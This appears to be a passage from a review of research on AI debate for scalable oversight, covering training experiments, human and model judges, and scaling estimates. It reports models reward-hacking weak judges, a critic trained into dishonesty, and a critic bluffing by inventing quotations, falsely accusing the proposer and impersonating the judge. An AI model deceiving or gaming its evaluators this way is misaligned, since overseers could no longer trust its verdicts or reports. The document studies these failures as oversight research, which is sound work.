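Debate closed about 45% of the gap between an ordinary AI judge and an answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). The team considers the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, and in practice this is surely right, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop training then.

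The published 99.87% probability that debate was better overstates the evidence for its two-point lead. The team ran training three times without a critic, four times with one, and once on the true answers. They note that the probability is too high because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

For stability, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A model that learns more slowly would also take more steps to learn to exploit the judge, so these settings may partly explain why debate's accuracy lasted. They are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the proposers in debate also behaved differently and reached a higher peak.

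The team also tried telling the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and occasionally revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it stopped following the instruction, and peak accuracy was close to that of the ordinary runs, both with and without a critic. This bears on Fabien Roger's question of whether reward pushes a model towards honesty strongly enough to overcome a contrary motive. But a sentence in a prompt is a weak motive. The team calls the test mild and leaves tests of models that have learned to misbehave for future work.

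### What training does to the critic

Training made the critic less honest. One version of its prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" whose duty was to confirm correct solutions. But the critic gained reward only when the proposer lost it, so confirming a correct solution lowered the critic's reward. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end. It learned to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. A prompt that told the critic to attack led to the same behaviour.

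This matters for the gains that Elasky and colleagues found with critics that were free to agree, because once a critic is trained to win every time, its agreement or disagreement no longer gives the judge any information.

In early runs without a length limit, the critic's responses grew longer and longer, the judge favoured them, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The team stopped this with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding it. They think that a model trained by debate will hack its judge unless developers restrict the players in some such way. But even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

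The paper also describes a concurrent experiment in which another team trained a model from the Qwen3 family on easier mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer also became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and did so more as training went on. The DeepMind researchers point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and suspect that this led the other team to limit how long it could reason. Their own problems left their model more to learn. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models, judges and rules, so nobody yet knows which of these differences determines whether a critic learns to exploit the judge.

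Both results matter much less if the critic doesn't need training. Arcadia Alignment, a group that works on scalable oversight, tested whether it does in 2026, without training any model. They took 28 problems from programming, formal proof and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated how likely the proposer was to be right in each exchange. Choosing the solution expected to score best with the judge imitates a proposer trained to win, and choosing the most damaging critique imitates a trained critic. The full tree of exchanges takes about 52,500 calls per problem and costs around $500.

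When the group selected solutions by the judge's opinion alone, the programming results showed reward hacking, with accuracy falling as the win rate rose. Adding one ordinary, unselected critique reduced reward hacking on programming and formal proof. Using the best of ten critiques instead barely changed the proposer's accuracy. A round of rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, and selecting the best rebuttals again added almost nothing.

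The DeepMind team concluded nearly the opposite, that the proposer and critic must learn together, because in preliminary runs a ready-made critic that did not train alongside the proposer did no better than having no critic.

The disagreement may come from the difference between selecting answers and training a model. Selection can only pick from what the model would already write about one problem, whereas training can find a trick that works on every problem. Impersonating the judge was one such trick. The DeepMind results suggest that such tricks spread easily. The gap in reward between training problems and new ones was smaller with an AI judge than with true answers, apparently because the judge's weaknesses are the same on every problem while mathematical skills are specific to each one. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation of selection and adds that its samples were too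 noisy to reveal a small benefit from a better critic. The DeepMind evidence on whether critics need training therefore probably deserves more weight, even though those runs were preliminary.

In another experiment, the DeepMind team froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions with reasonable accuracy when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to persuade. If so, better critics will help little until the judges improve.

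All of this concerns problems with a definite answer. Two earlier projects trained debaters on QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judge. The first found no significant gain in judge accuracy. The second, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reported one. Debate training is meant for work that has no answer key, such as open-ended research or summaries of long documents. The DeepMind researchers expect judges of such work to find it substantially harder to tell sound reasoning from a plausible imitation.

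### People as judges

Michael's team and Khan's team had tested people on stories they could not see, and these judges relied heavily on verified quotations. Carro and colleagues tested people without such quotations. They recruited 507 participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and used the same statements and debaters as with their model judges. In the debate condition, each person chose a statement, read one debate and chose again.

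| What the person read | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on the same statements | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, with a related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 38 and then 53 of 92 people. The final score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. The starting score was also unusually low. People in the other two groups began at about 51%, as expected if they knew nothing about the topic. Some of the improvement may therefore be a return to chance level after an unlucky start.

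The way people changed their minds is better evidence that the debates helped. Of the 54 people who started with the false statement, 19 switched to the true one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the true statement switched to the false one. If people had guessed again, both groups would have switched at about the same rate.

The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, such as one about an accident in 2000 after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft. The final score on these questions, 58.4%, is close to the score on the debated statements but not significantly different from chance, so the suggestion remains unproven.

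People also tended to be more accurate when they were more confident. Participants who read a debate on the statements before judging them made the correct final choice 61.3% of the time, and those who were at least 75% confident did so 74% of the time. A developer could accept confident verdicts and send the others to more judges, although a threshold of 85% kept only just over a quarter of the verdicts and raised accuracy only to 75%.

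Combining several people's answers helped more than letting them confer. The researchers grouped individual answers and took a confidence-weighted vote, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. When people discussed the debate with each other, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 became more accurate and Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate looks promising for human supervisors and doubtful for weaker AI ones. But the human judges started at or below chance, while the models already got most answers right. The researchers think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that these models had probably seen the relevant facts in training.

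GPT-5.2 improved more than people did relative to its initial errors, which fell by about 37%, against 28% for people. Even the least accurate of the five proprietary judges was right far more often after a debate than people were. Asking GPT-5.2 alone would have produced more correct answers to these questions than showing people a debate.

The versions of the experiment with planted beliefs are more informative because they put judges closer to the position of a mistaken person. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a true general belief rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after the debate, while those with a false one fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, so the debate seems to have reinforced their existing beliefs. Among judges with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The model that used debates best when relying on its own knowledge was therefore among the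 worst at giving up a planted error. Judges had instructions both to keep to their assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so the differences may partly reflect how each model resolves that conflict.

Model judges on panels also copied each other's errors. When panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models, which didn't have to reach a consensus, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Several copies of one model therefore can't be relied on to correct each other.

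Given these results, experiments with weak models as judges may understate how much debate helps an uninformed person, and may not reveal the mistakes a person would make. The DeepMind team argues that developers may well use last year's model to judge this year's, in which case these experiments resemble the real arrangement quite closely. Training also needs many thousands of verdicts, which people could hardly supply. But someone still has to establish that the first judge in the series is reliable. The evidence that people can do so through debate, on claims they cannot check against a text, comes mainly from the 92 participants in the first row of the table.

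### Larger gaps

An experimenter can widen the gap between judge and debaters by weakening the judge or by strengthening the debaters.

The DeepMind team weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer quickly hacked this judge. A critique delayed the hacking, and letting the proposer write a rebuttal delayed it further. Solution, critique and rebuttal with the weak judge nearly matched the accuracy of solution and critique with the normal one. This is the clearest case so far of an extra round helping. Rebuttals had made little difference when Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues only prompted their models, and they made none here with the normal judge, which was already reliable.

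The transcripts are less encouraging, because the critic mostly bluffed when facing the weak judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put its accusations in bold type and capitals. When the proposer could reply, it copied the critic's style. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal, but the team says it had hoped the models would learn different behaviour.

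The evidence on stronger debaters is mostly about trends. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, more persuasive models had a larger advantage from telling the truth in debate. The same trend appeared when the judge read one argument for one side, but consultancy showed no consistent trend. Each result is based on five arguing models, four of which were versions of Claude (two models, each with and without a calculator). GPT-4o-mini judged them all.

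*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* goes furthest in quantifying a large gap. The researchers measured how often different judges picked the right side in debates between copies of different models. They used the results to fit two ratings for each model, one as a judge and one as a debater, with chess's Elo formula, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models' answers they prefer.

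The researchers find it promising that debater ratings on TruthfulQA are flat, because this suggests that a stronger model is no better at misleading the judge. The ratings are flat partly because both debaters are copies of one model, so greater eloquence helps both sides alike. Judges who answered from memory would also produce flat ratings, but the researchers found similar scaling on QuALITY, where a judge cannot do that.

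Everything after the fitted lines is calculation. The researchers assume that a judge may supervise a much stronger model in several stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. The whole chain succeeds only if every stage does:

*p*(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Two stages that each succeed 72% of the time, for example, both succeed about 52% of the time. The researchers assumed that the fitted lines stay straight beyond the tested models and chose the number of stages that gives the highest overall success rate. For debate with a general gap of 400 points, that rate was 51.7%, and it falls towards about 50% as the gap grows.

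As the researchers point out, a judge that tossed a coin would succeed half the time in a single stage, so 51.7% is hardly a sign of successful supervision. It is not a measured failure rate either, because no judge in the experiment supervised a chain of models. Winning a debate about a popular misconception does not make the winning model's successor trustworthy. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, although an error in an early stage could easily damage the later ones.

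The estimate also depends on debaters that were prompted but not trained to debate. The researchers could not fine-tune most of their models, which they name as a limitation. If training makes debaters better at fooling a given judge, the flat line for debaters would start to rise and the estimate would fall. In the DeepMind runs without a word limit, the critic came to win almost every debate, whether or not the solution it attacked was correct.
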